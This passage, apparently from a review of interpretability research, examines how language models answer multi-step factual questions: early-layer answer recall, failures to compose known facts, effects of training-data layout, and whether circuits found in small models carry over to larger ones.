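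If each layer took one step, the model would need the first bridge to find the second, and so on to the answer. An answer readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge can't have come from that chain, unless the bridge was already present in a form that Patchscopes could not decode. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls likely answers directly at the last token, which has access to the whole question, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them.

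Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and common answers such as countries can appear by chance. The four-hop reversal remained in Llama3-8B's averages after strong filtering, but the published frequencies for individual questions were not checked this way. Information that can be read from a model's activations may also have little influence on its answer. When Liu and colleagues corrupted early activations, corrupting those at the last tokens affected GPT-J's answers more than corrupting those at the subject, but it had much less effect in Llama3-8B. The early answer may therefore be a by-product in Llama3-8B, where inversion is so common, and the model may rely mostly on a slower chain to produce its final answer.

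Inversion also says little about puzzles with rules in the prompt, where a model has nothing to recall before it reads the rules.

A model can know every fact needed to answer a multi-step question and still get it wrong. Based on Liu and colleagues' counts, among questions for which it knew each step, Llama3-8B failed on 41 per cent of those with two hops and 59 per cent of those with three or four.

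Venuto and Venuto studied a possible cause in an eight-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on 4,000 artificial facts about 200 entities. As in Kohli and colleagues' two-step experiment, the two-step training examples omitted 5 per cent of the facts, and the model's accuracy on combinations of these facts stayed near zero.

The upper layers look up the second fact, and they may not have access to a fact the model has seen only on its own. Venuto and Venuto therefore added a second copy of each fact, with a meaningless token in front to shift the copy to the position where the second step normally takes place. After long training, the model also combined the held-out facts perfectly.

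The copies alone were not enough. The model failed on held-out facts if only those facts had the new format, and on all combinations if training contained no two-step examples. It partly succeeded when only some of the held-out facts had the new format. On a sparser set with 2,000 entities, accuracy on held-out combinations rose but didn't reach 100 per cent by the end of the training run. These results show that the layout of the training data can cause the failure, but the evidence consists only of accuracy scores, so it's unclear which circuit the model uses after the change.

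### Do small circuits predict large ones?

The evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones is strongest for single components. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used artificial sequences to identify four induction heads in the pretrained model OLMoE. On ordinary text, at places where induction helps, removing these heads damaged the model's top predictions 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. For tasks that combine several operations, however, model families used different attention patterns, and a test designed for one family did not work for another.

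A circuit may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across three models. Each variant's circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, this held in one direction only, and in seven it held in neither. Circuits can also differ between models of different sizes in the same family. Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups of heads as Gemma-2-9B, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of passing through the decision heads.

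We therefore cannot safely infer from the tree model that a language model climbs one edge per layer. Small models are more useful for finding out what makes a task hard. Both small and pretrained models fail when a fact becomes available too late for the second step, even though their circuits may differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to keep using small models. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of real data, mostly stayed near chance on silent two-step questions, so comparing them revealed little about which architecture reasons better. Comparing models with at most 100 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks, did reveal such differences.

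### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that it is absent, partly because large models have spare components. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the main heads that read rules and facts often did little damage, and suggest that other heads took over. In Mistral-7B, *A Implies B* found that patching heads one at a time partly missed a group in layer 9. The group's effect became clear only when the researchers patched all the heads that share the same keys and values together.

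The task can also hide a mechanism. A puzzle that requires only one rule has no chain for a model to climb, and path merging would be hard to recognize in a two-step puzzle. If a model can't solve the task, as with most of the models in *Physics of Language Models*, there may be no circuit to find, but a model that has learned the task could still have one.

A negative result would mean more if the model reliably solved deep problems without writing out its steps, and if researchers had already used the same method to find the mechanism in a small model on the same puzzles. Qwen3-32B would suit this test because it could search star graphs five edges deep after fine-tuning. Researchers could patch whole groups of its attention heads and test whether the nodes between the goal and the centre affect its answer in the order that a backward climb requires.
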